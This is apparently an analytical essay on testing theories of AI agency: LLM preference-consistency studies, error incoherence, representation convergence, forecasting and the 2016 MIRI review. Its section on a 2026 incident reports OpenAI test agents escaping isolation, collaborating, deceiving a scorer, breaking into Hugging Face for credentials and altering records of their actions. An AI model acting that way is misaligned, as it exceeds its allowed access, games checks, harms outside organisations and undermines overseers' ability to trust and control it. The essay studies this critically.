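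Experiments can show how many real agents meet the theorem's assumptions and what happens when agents don't, but they can't refute the theorem itself. The assumption that the agent sees its whole environment is especially unrealistic, and a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), tries to remove it.

### Asking models which outcome they prefer

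Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function by having models choose between pairs of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from getting a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The main text reports 23 models, but the appendix lists 33. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

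P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The researchers estimated the utilities from the model's choices in some pairs and used them to predict its choices in others.

The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. For the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses at random. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

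These results are strong evidence that the models don't answer at random. They are much weaker evidence that the models have real preferences rather than imitate human ones, because a model that had learned from human writing which outcomes people consider better would also rank them consistently. A larger model would learn this ranking more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities to each other, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. We would expect this similarity if the models were imitating people.

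Their most surprising results are harder to explain in this way. For example, they report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences if someone asks directly. This number depends on another bridge assumption, that the utility of saving N lives follows the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in their b values. Suppose a is 0.2, d is 0.46, and all the variances are 0.5. The model would choose the country with the higher b only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal, but the formula would give an exchange rate of ten to one. So a modest tendency in the answers can look like an extreme value judgement.

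### Do forced choices create the pattern?

When a model must answer "A" or "B", it has no option for indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference between two outcomes, they often chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. They average the answers over both orders of the outcomes, so that this pattern counts as a 50% preference, and the resulting utilities predict other choices better.

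This improvement is weak evidence for their interpretation. Averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of choosing one letter, so the predictions should improve even if the interpretation is wrong.

The utilities also stayed highly correlated when the wording, the language, the option labels and the surrounding text were changed, so one phrase is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. But the reported checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and every version still required a choice between two described outcomes.

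Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts of money instead. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. They asked about a person's preferences, not the model's own, so this doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it shows that a model can be inconsistent about amounts, which a test based only on choices might not detect.

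### Stronger and weaker versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test. If a model prefers A to B, it should usually also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder. A ladder might run from a drug that eases a disease's symptoms to one that cures it. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

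They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passes on a given ladder and statement if it chooses each version at least as often as any worse version. The table shows how often each of three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed. The last column gives the error rate per step up the ladder that would produce that score if the steps were independent.

| Model | Reasoning | Passed | Reversals per step |
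|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 20% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 9% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 10% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 5% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 14% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 9% |

The scores are low partly because a single small dip in seven versions counts as a failure. But the test is also lenient, because a model that preferred the other statement to every version on the ladder would pass.

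The two studies can both be right. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so even a rough ranking will rarely produce a cycle. The versions on a ladder are close in value, so small errors in the ranking can reverse their order. The larger models' low rate of cycles shows that they have a rough ranking, but not that it is precise enough to predict close choices.

The studies' findings differ more on model size. Mazeika and colleagues compared a wide range of models, some of them very small, and found that larger models were more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues found that the standard GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller Mini. They suggest that the techniques developers use to make small models from larger ones might be responsible, but say this needs more research. Consistency could rise with size among weak models and depend more on training among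 stronger ones.

### Would a model work for what it prefers?

People usually make an effort to get what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used this as a bridge assumption. They first repeated the preference test on seven newer models with four kinds of outcome. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the earlier finding held.

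The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing which outcome each would fund.

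If the rankings motivated the models, they should have written better entries for a high-ranked prize, whereas the prize should have made no difference if the models were only answering questions about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompts in other ways to check that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognise them.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won | Clear improvement |
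|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 cases |
| Urging the model to try hard against not urging it | 76.8% | 25 of 28 cases |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 cases |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | Quality usually fell |

The experiment rules out a large effect of preferences but not a tiny one. Its 95% confidence interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%. By a rough calculation, the result favours a theory that predicts 50% over one that predicts 55% by about 64 to 1, or 6 bits. It slightly favours a theory that predicts 52% over one that predicts 50%.

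One could still argue that the models have preferences. Many of the prizes involved saving lives, and a model might do equally good work for any of them. It might also not have believed that a sponsor existed, though the harmful prizes did affect its work. The choice of tasks matters too. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that urging models to try hard did not improve their scores on three standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. Such tests would have been useless here because a model already doing its best can't do better for a prize.

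The result counts against the claim that consistent answers reveal what a model would work for, but not against the finding that the answers are consistent.

### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele and colleagues studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. Their error-incoherence score is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than squared bias.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a small model and a large model each answer five times.

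| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12, 14, 13, 16, 10 | 9, 11, 12, 13, 10 |
| Average answer | 13 | 11 |
| Squared bias | 3² = 9 | 1² = 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 2 |
| Total error | 13 | 3 |
| Error-incoherence | 4/13 = 31% | 2/3 = 67% |

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. The large model has lower bias and variance, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because its bias fell faster than its variance. A rise in this score therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

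As a model improves, it could complete more long tasks while its remaining failures become more random. In that sense it could become less coherent, a suggestion that one commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* finds ridiculous because companies are competing to build models that stay coherent over longer tasks.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included programming and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distances with a similar measure based on probabilities. Two other versions of the measure gave similar results.

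In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose as models got larger, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

They also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks did this better, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path. The same study also reports results from Sohl-Dickstein's original survey, in which one group of people ranked animals, machines, people and organisations by intelligence and other groups ranked them by coherence. Those ranked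 as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. It measures their opinions, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Does longer reasoning make models erratic?

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models. We can illustrate how this might happen with an imaginary agent whose abilities stay the same. A mistaken belief ruins 5% of its tasks, and in the rest it makes a random slip at 2% of steps. Random slips cause 78% of its failures in tasks with 10 steps and 94% in tasks with 100. Its failures become more random only because longer tasks give it more chances to slip. Both the hot mess theory and the consistent-pursuit theory could predict this pattern.

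Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing attempts at the same question. Error-incoherence was substantially higher when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on that question, though its accuracy was about the same. The question's difficulty can't explain this difference, but long reasoning might be a sign of uncertainty rather than a cause of scattered answers.

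A better test is to change how much a model reasons. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models chose more consistently with reasoning switched on. Both results suggest that reasoning often makes models more consistent, and that an unusually long attempt indicates difficulty.

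Averaging several attempts also reduces error-incoherence. In tests of o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. In the invented example, averaging eight attempts by the small model would cut its variance from 4 to 0.5 and its error-incoherence from 31% to 5%. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo its first attempt.

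*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single score combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies. An engineer can reduce random slips by averaging, whatever their cause, but averaging won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

The experiments also don't test the danger that worries many supporters of consistent pursuit, which is that a model will consistently pursue a goal its developers got wrong. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training goals for these tasks were about right. If developers had mistakenly rewarded the answer 12 when the right answer was 10, a model that learned this perfectly would answer 12 every time. Its squared error would be 4, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence would be zero. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this kind could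 come to dominate as models improve. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the experiments couldn't justify conclusions about future alignment even if they had come out the other way.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

What Mazeika and colleagues found about larger models doesn't contradict what Hägele and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things.

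| | Mazeika and colleagues | Hägele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two outcomes | Solve a problem |
| Is there a right answer? | No | Yes |
| What counts as consistent? | Choices that fit one ranking | Mistakes that repeat |
| Treatment of repeated answers | Average them | Measure how much they vary |
| Larger models | More consistent | More consistent on easy questions only |

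How a study treats repeated answers is especially important, because Mazeika and colleagues average out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measure. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% of the time, and x over z 85% of the time. A utility function fits these choices almost perfectly. But if we ask the model twice whether it prefers x or y, its two answers will differ 42% of the time. The same model could therefore seem very consistent in one study and erratic in the other.

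Researchers could compare the theories directly by testing whether a model's failures tend to lead towards outcomes it prefers. They would first find out which outcomes the model prefers, then give it long tasks in which a mistake could lead towards a preferred outcome or away from it. The consistent-pursuit theory predicts that failures will lean towards the preferred outcome, while the hot mess theory predicts that they will go in either direction about equally often. For example, the first theory might predict that 70% of failures will lead towards the preferred outcome, and the second 50%. If 65 out of 100 failures did so, the likelihood ratio would be 54 in favour of consistent pursuit. The mistakes should be equally easy to make in both directions, or the difference might have nothing to do with the model's preferences.

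### Do different networks learn the same thing?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) claims that different networks' representations are becoming more alike. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar. The paper proposes that this happens because all these networks are approaching one statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's realm of ideal forms.

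To measure the similarity between a vision model and a language model, we could take 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, we would find the ten others closest to it in the vision model, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If seven of the ten match, the overlap is 70%, compared with about 1% by chance.

The hypothesis also says what the shared model should contain. The similarity of two events in a network should reflect how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

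PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

If two events each have a probability of 10% and occur together 4% of the time, they occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Later work disputes both how similarity is measured and what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that networks learn surprisingly similar representations, but points out that better performance goes with greater similarity only when researchers measure the overlap of nearest neighbours. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the similarity may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as models grow.

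Researchers can check whether a rise in similarity scores is evidence of convergence by pairing photographs with the wrong captions. Suppose the score rises from 0.10 for small models to 0.20 for large ones with the right captions, and from 0.05 to 0.15 with the wrong ones. The difference between right and wrong captions is 0.05 for both sizes, so the rise would not be evidence of convergence.

Even if networks do converge, that wouldn't show that they are approaching reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises an old problem from philosophy. If something in an animal's brain responds to horses and also to cows in the dark, correlations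 alone can't determine whether it represents only horses or also cows in the dark, because it correlates with both. The paper recommends studying what a network does with a representation when it performs a task.

Overlapping training data could explain much of the agreement, as it could for the similar preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. To test this, researchers could train networks on data from sources with as little in common as possible. The networks should still converge if they are learning to represent reality, but much less if they are only learning what people tend to photograph and write about.

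### From today's models to more capable ones

The theorem about world models may apply even better to future agents than to present ones, since future agents are likely to reach distant goals more reliably. Experimental trends may not carry over to future models as well. The three commercial models that Hägele and colleagues tested came out in 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

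Two theories can agree about the models in an experiment and disagree completely about later ones. Suppose a model's squared bias starts at 8 and its variance at 2, and each time developers make the model ten times larger, the squared bias falls to a quarter and the variance to half. In a second version, developers have also trained the model towards a slightly wrong goal, which adds 0.1 to the squared bias at every size.

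| Increase in size | Error-incoherence with the right goal | Error-incoherence with a slightly wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 100 times | 50% | 45% |
| 10,000 times | 80% | 49% |
| 1 million times | 94% | 23% |
| 100 million times | 98% | 7% |

The largest model with the right goal fails almost entirely at random, while the largest model with the wrong goal fails in nearly the same way every time. An experimenter who tested only the first two sizes could easily miss this difference, because error-incoherence rises between them with either goal. Testing more models of those two sizes would help to measure the trend, but wouldn't show where it reverses. Measuring whether the training goal is slightly wrong would be more useful.

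Models also differ in more than size. Switching on reasoning in GPT-5.4 raised its pass rate on the ladder tests by 17 to 33 percentage points. A theory based only on size would not account for this, and developers may invent other techniques with effects as large.

Researchers can test a method of extrapolation on existing models by hiding the results for the largest ones and trying to predict them. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25% of the ladder tests and Mini passed 54%. The standard model passed only 41%, although extending the trend would have predicted more than 54%. The trend failed at the next model in the same family, a much smaller jump than the one from today's chatbots to a system more capable than any person.

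## Observed behaviour and predictions checked afterwards

AI systems sometimes do things that no experimenter set out to test. We can compare this behaviour with predictions that people made before the systems existed and so could not have shaped to fit the results. This only works if the predictions apply to systems we can already observe. Critics of the best-known theories of AI risk say those theories make no such predictions.

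### Are theories of AI risk unfalsifiable?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. They ask instead for testable predictions about earlier systems, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable".

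The book's online appendix mentions existing models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. A commenter on their essay answers that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent person with selfish aims could cause a disaster.

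Most chatbots are friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence about their motives, because developers trained them until they sounded friendly. If so, friendly words are very probable whether or not the models are hiding malice, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Barnett and colleagues object that we could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner might bring them too. But we trust the coworker largely because people have shared food at work countless times and hardly anyone has poisoned it. We have no such base rate for systems more powerful than people. The example is a good reason to start with a low probability that today's models are hiding malice, but it doesn't make their friendly words strong evidence about later systems.

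Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. If they are right, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and the prediction is failing. So the two complaints must apply to different versions of the theory. The version that covers today's models has lost some support, while the version that covers only much more powerful systems can't be tested on today's models.

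It is often unclear which version somebody held. In a forum debate about the same complaint, one participant recalled that researchers in 2019 were writing about household robots that would break things because nobody had told them not to. The participant predicted that if someone built a robot that cleaned a room without such accidents, many of those researchers would say this had never been the hard part. Another participant quoted a comment from that period warning that methods for protecting vases might not work on a superintelligence. The first participant thought this was only weak evidence of what people had believed. A probability written down in 2019 would have settled the matter, but neither participant could point to one.

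### Replies to the charge

One reply is that some dangers appear only in very capable systems. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* gives the example of a system that behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it, which a weak model may be unable to do. In the forum debate, somebody compared using weak models to test claims about such systems to judging a theory of Go by chess moves.

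People who say friendly chatbots don't count against a theory because it concerns later systems also have to accept that badly behaved chatbots don't count for it. Someone who thinks present systems resemble later ones in some respects can use both kinds of observation, but only as weak evidence.

Others reply that several early predictions have come true. We can check each prediction by comparing its original wording with what happened.

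Supporters of optimistic theories also need to say what evidence would count against them. Barnett and colleagues argue that what a developer trains for strongly predicts how a model will behave, and that developers make models safer by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. The first claim is hard to test because a supporter could explain almost any misconduct by saying the developer had accidentally trained for it. The claim about fixing problems is easier to test because it implies that serious incidents should become rarer for a given amount of use. Its supporters could say in advance how many incidents would change their minds.

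### A prediction from 2008

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this because survival, access and resources are useful for almost any goal, including winning at chess. The power-seeking theorems discussed earlier are later attempts to make this idea exact.

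In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the intrusion.

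Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They had found another way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

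| Omohundro's prediction | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Breaks into other machines | Agents entered systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Acquires resources | Agents sought credentials, internet access and shared tools |
| Resists being turned off | Some agents risked ending their own runs to get information for the others |
| Copies itself | Not among the main findings |

The first two rows fit both the prediction and Omohundro's reason for it well. An AI program sorted the stated motives of 100 agents, each of which could have several. The stated motives included getting information about the scorer or access to it for 97 agents, getting solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials for 66. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and they warn that the program made mistakes in other parts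 of their work.

The third row fits less well. An agent that cared only about its own task should have avoided experiments that could end its run before it had finished. Agents that cared about the group's success might take such risks, but we can't tell from Omohundro's argument which kind of agent to expect. Some agents also thought they had little chance of passing, and so had little to lose. A critic in another forum discussion says that models which had resisted shutdown in an experiment stopped resisting when they were instructed to allow it. If the intrusion counts as evidence for the theory, observations like these should count against it.

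### Rival explanations of the intrusion

Several explanations predict some of the same behaviour:

- The agents sought access because it helps with almost any goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that training on long tasks gives models goals based on success, including the goal of gaining capabilities that make them more successful.
- The agents were cheating on a test. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on the view that they used forbidden means but wanted nothing beyond completing the task.
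- They had learned a bad habit in training. Willison (2026) suspects that the key to the incident is that it began while OpenAI was training a new model with automatic rewards.
- They didn't know how to stop. OpenAI's account of its response, quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, says that agents with broken or impossible tasks should ask for clarification or stop safely.
- They were following one another. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

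OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards, which helps explain why they could get so far but not why they tried.

These explanations overlap, because Omohundro's robot, whose only goal is to win at chess, would also be using forbidden means to complete its task. Calling the intrusion cheating therefore doesn't count against his prediction. ndurner also reports an objection from the researcher Herbie Bradley, that such cheating doesn't imply the theory's other predictions, such as self-preservation and resistance to correction. This objection is stronger because the theory predicts those behaviours, while a mere tendency to cheat on tests gives no reason to expect them.

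Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. If agents with solvable tasks rarely sought unauthorised access, the broken tasks would look more important. If agents seldom broke in when working alone, the influence of other agents would look more important. If a model sought access even though its developers had never rewarded cheating during training, that would favour the general theory over the theory of a bad habit. The investigators couldn't run such tests on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

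Early explanations can also be wrong. thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that learning about the scorer seemed to be the stronger motive, though they found the two hard to tell apart. This correction would matter a great deal for a theory about which secrets agents try to steal, but it makes little difference to the prediction about access, since the agents were using access as a means to something else in either case.

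### How much one event is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that the general theory gave an event like this a probability of 0.7, and the theory of a bad habit gave it 0.4. The likelihood ratio is

0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

This is 0.81 bits of evidence. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two theories should now give the general theory a probability of 64%. Reaching the 27 bits needed in the earlier example with 100 million candidates would take 34 independent events of this kind, all favouring the same theory.

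But even if the general theory is right, we shouldn't expect 34 such events in a row. The general theory gives a probability of 0.3 to nothing happening, while its rival gives 0.6, so each uneventful occasion is one bit of evidence against the general theory. If the general theory is right, it gains 0.81 bits on 70% of occasions and loses one bit on the rest, an average gain of 0.27 bits per occasion. Reaching 27 bits would then take about 102 occasions.

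The 700 agents don't count as 700 independent events. About 95% of those involved were copies of one research model, and they read each other's messages. Once an agent found a way in and told the others, many more joined within hours. A similar intrusion by another company's model, trained differently, would be much better evidence than another 700 copies.

### Vague wording

Omohundro's prediction doesn't include a date, a level of capability or a probability, and it applies only to systems without special precautions. If a system behaves well, a supporter can say it isn't advanced enough or that its developers took precautions. "Resources" could also mean anything from a few more seconds of computing time to control of a data centre.

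The table gives invented probabilities that a developer will report at least one event in the next year that meets a particular definition.

| What counts as a success | General theory | Rival | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of something outside the task | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Breaking into another organisation to get something useful for the task | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 0.8 |
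| Breaking in even though the agent could easily complete the task without doing so | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 2.6 |

A broad definition makes a prediction more likely to succeed, but the success is less informative. People exaggerate the evidence when they count a prediction as successful under the broad definition but give it the weight it would deserve under the narrow one. The intrusion clearly meets the second definition, but it may not meet the third, because many of the agents had impossible tasks and thought the scorer would reject the answers they had.

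### Hindsight

After an event, people tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. Suppose a theory's supporter would have given an event a probability of 0.3 beforehand, and the rival theory gave it 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, but if the supporter now remembers a probability of 0.7, the ratio seems to be 3.5. Repeating this mistake for ten independent events would multiply the odds in favour of the theory by about 276,000 instead of about 58.

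One remedy is to write down what surprised you. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra lists five things she had wrong before she joined the investigation. She had thought that a few agents might have escaped separately, and that they wanted the answers to their tasks. She hadn't expected the agents to communicate so much, help each other so willingly, or try so hard to alter the records of their own actions. Her list is a useful check on anyone who now finds the incident obvious, although she wrote it afterwards from memory.

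A forecast written down beforehand is better. In the forum debate about past predictions, one researcher looked up forecasts from 2018 and found a 7.5% probability for one route to transformative AI by 2028. The researcher also admitted overestimating how important one kind of training would be. Readers can check the 7.5% forecast against the outcome in 2028, but they would have to interpret years of old posts to judge the claim about training.

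### Selective reporting

We hear about intrusions more often than about agents that finish their work. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the intrusion began soon joined the attack, which shows how agents behaved once they were in contact with the group. If OpenAI had started 30,000 agents in total, the 700 that took part would be only about 2% of them. That percentage is closer to how often an agent ended up in the attack, but many of the others may never have found the board, so we can't assume that they would have refused to join.

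Suppose one theory gives each of 1,000 independent deployments a 1% chance of a serious incident, and another gives each a 0.5% chance. If we learn only that at least one incident occurred, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01, because both theories make that almost certain. If we learn that there were exactly ten, the ratio is about 7 in favour of the first theory, or 2.8 bits of evidence. We can only use the count this way if developers report every incident and we know how many deployments there were.

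The choice of dates can also limit what the evidence shows. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that their formal period began on 26 June, but that almost everything they read came from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and continued to break into parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had a reason for the end date, as it says the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But records from one week can't show whether this behaviour was becoming more common.

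### Dated probabilities and scoring rules

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by stating an exact event, a date and a probability. Once the date has passed, a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score for a single forecast is

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The logarithmic score is log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and a score closer to zero is better. The table shows both scores for the two theories in the invented example.

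| | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General theory (0.7) | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| Rival theory (0.4) | 0.36 | 0.16 | −1.32 | −0.74 |

If the event happens, the two theories' logarithmic scores differ by 0.81, the number of bits calculated earlier. The difference between their total scores over many forecasts therefore shows how far the evidence favours one of them, provided that each theory's probabilities take account of earlier results.

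Both rules discourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives them an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 90% to seem more confident worsens it to 0.25. If the event was clearly defined, they also can't improve their score afterwards by claiming to have meant something else.

Cotra thinks it "likely" that within six months, by around the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will be able to keep a hidden and unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. "Likely" could mean 60% or 90%. At 60%, her Brier score would be 0.16 if she is right and 0.36 if she is wrong. At 90%, it would be 0.01 or 0.81. Agents might also have the ability without using it, or use it without anyone noticing, so to score the forecast fairly, people would need to agree on a test of the ability before the deadline.

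### Who grades the predictions

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has graded its own predictions for 2025. Grading a whole year's predictions together makes it harder to mention only the successes. Forecasters can also give partial credit for numerical predictions. Suppose they expected a test score to rise from 40 to 80 during the year, and it reached 70. Reporting that progress was 75% of the predicted amount is more informative than marking the prediction wrong.

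The weakness is that the group graded its own predictions. Suppose 12 out of 20 predictions clearly came true, four clearly failed and four were ambiguous. A generous grader could report a success rate of 80% and a strict one 60%, without either misstating a fact. Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming an outside grader in advance, or by having a supporter and a critic grade the same list separately and publish where they disagree.

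Even a fair grade applies only to what the forecasters predicted. A group that correctly forecast test scores, company revenue and the length of tasks that agents can complete would deserve more trust about the speed of AI progress. Those successes would be much weaker evidence for its views about agents' future goals, because someone who expected equally fast progress but much safer systems could have made the same forecasts.

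## Expert judgement and the sorting of research

Funders and researchers have to decide which theories deserve years of work before all the forecasts can be checked. They ask experts because most theories of agency have no decisive test yet. An expert's opinion counts as evidence only if the expert is more likely to hold it when it is correct than when it is wrong. The same is true of philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem.

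### The 2016 review of agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. In 2016 Nate Soares was its executive director, and it worked mainly on agent foundations. That year Open Philanthropy, which funds research on the risks of AI, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. Few people outside MIRI clearly had the background to judge its work, so Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review.

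MIRI chose five recent results that it considered noteworthy and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by newer staff. Two of the four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. The outside reviewers judged how new, sound, difficult and significant each result was, while the advisers judged whether it would help to make AI safe. Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result because it was still confidential.

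Most of the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. They also agreed the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and deep learning still produces the most capable systems.

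Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant but still gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its judgement, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did. It also wanted the field to include people who thought differently, and it credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values.

### How far the reviewers agreed

We can compare the judgements in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", is about software that reasons about its own proofs. "Inductive Coherence" is about giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, such as the claim that a very distant digit of π is 7. "Asymptotic Convergence" is about predicting the results of calculations when the answers arrive after longer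 and longer delays.

| Paper | Outside reviewers: who could reproduce it? | Advisers: how promising for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | About 20 people could start at once and finish in under a year | One said fairly typical, one said less than usual |
| Inductive Coherence | No estimate | Less than usual, or no special relevance |
| Asymptotic Convergence | One said an expert in a couple of weeks, one said a good graduate student in a day or two | Less than usual, or no special relevance |

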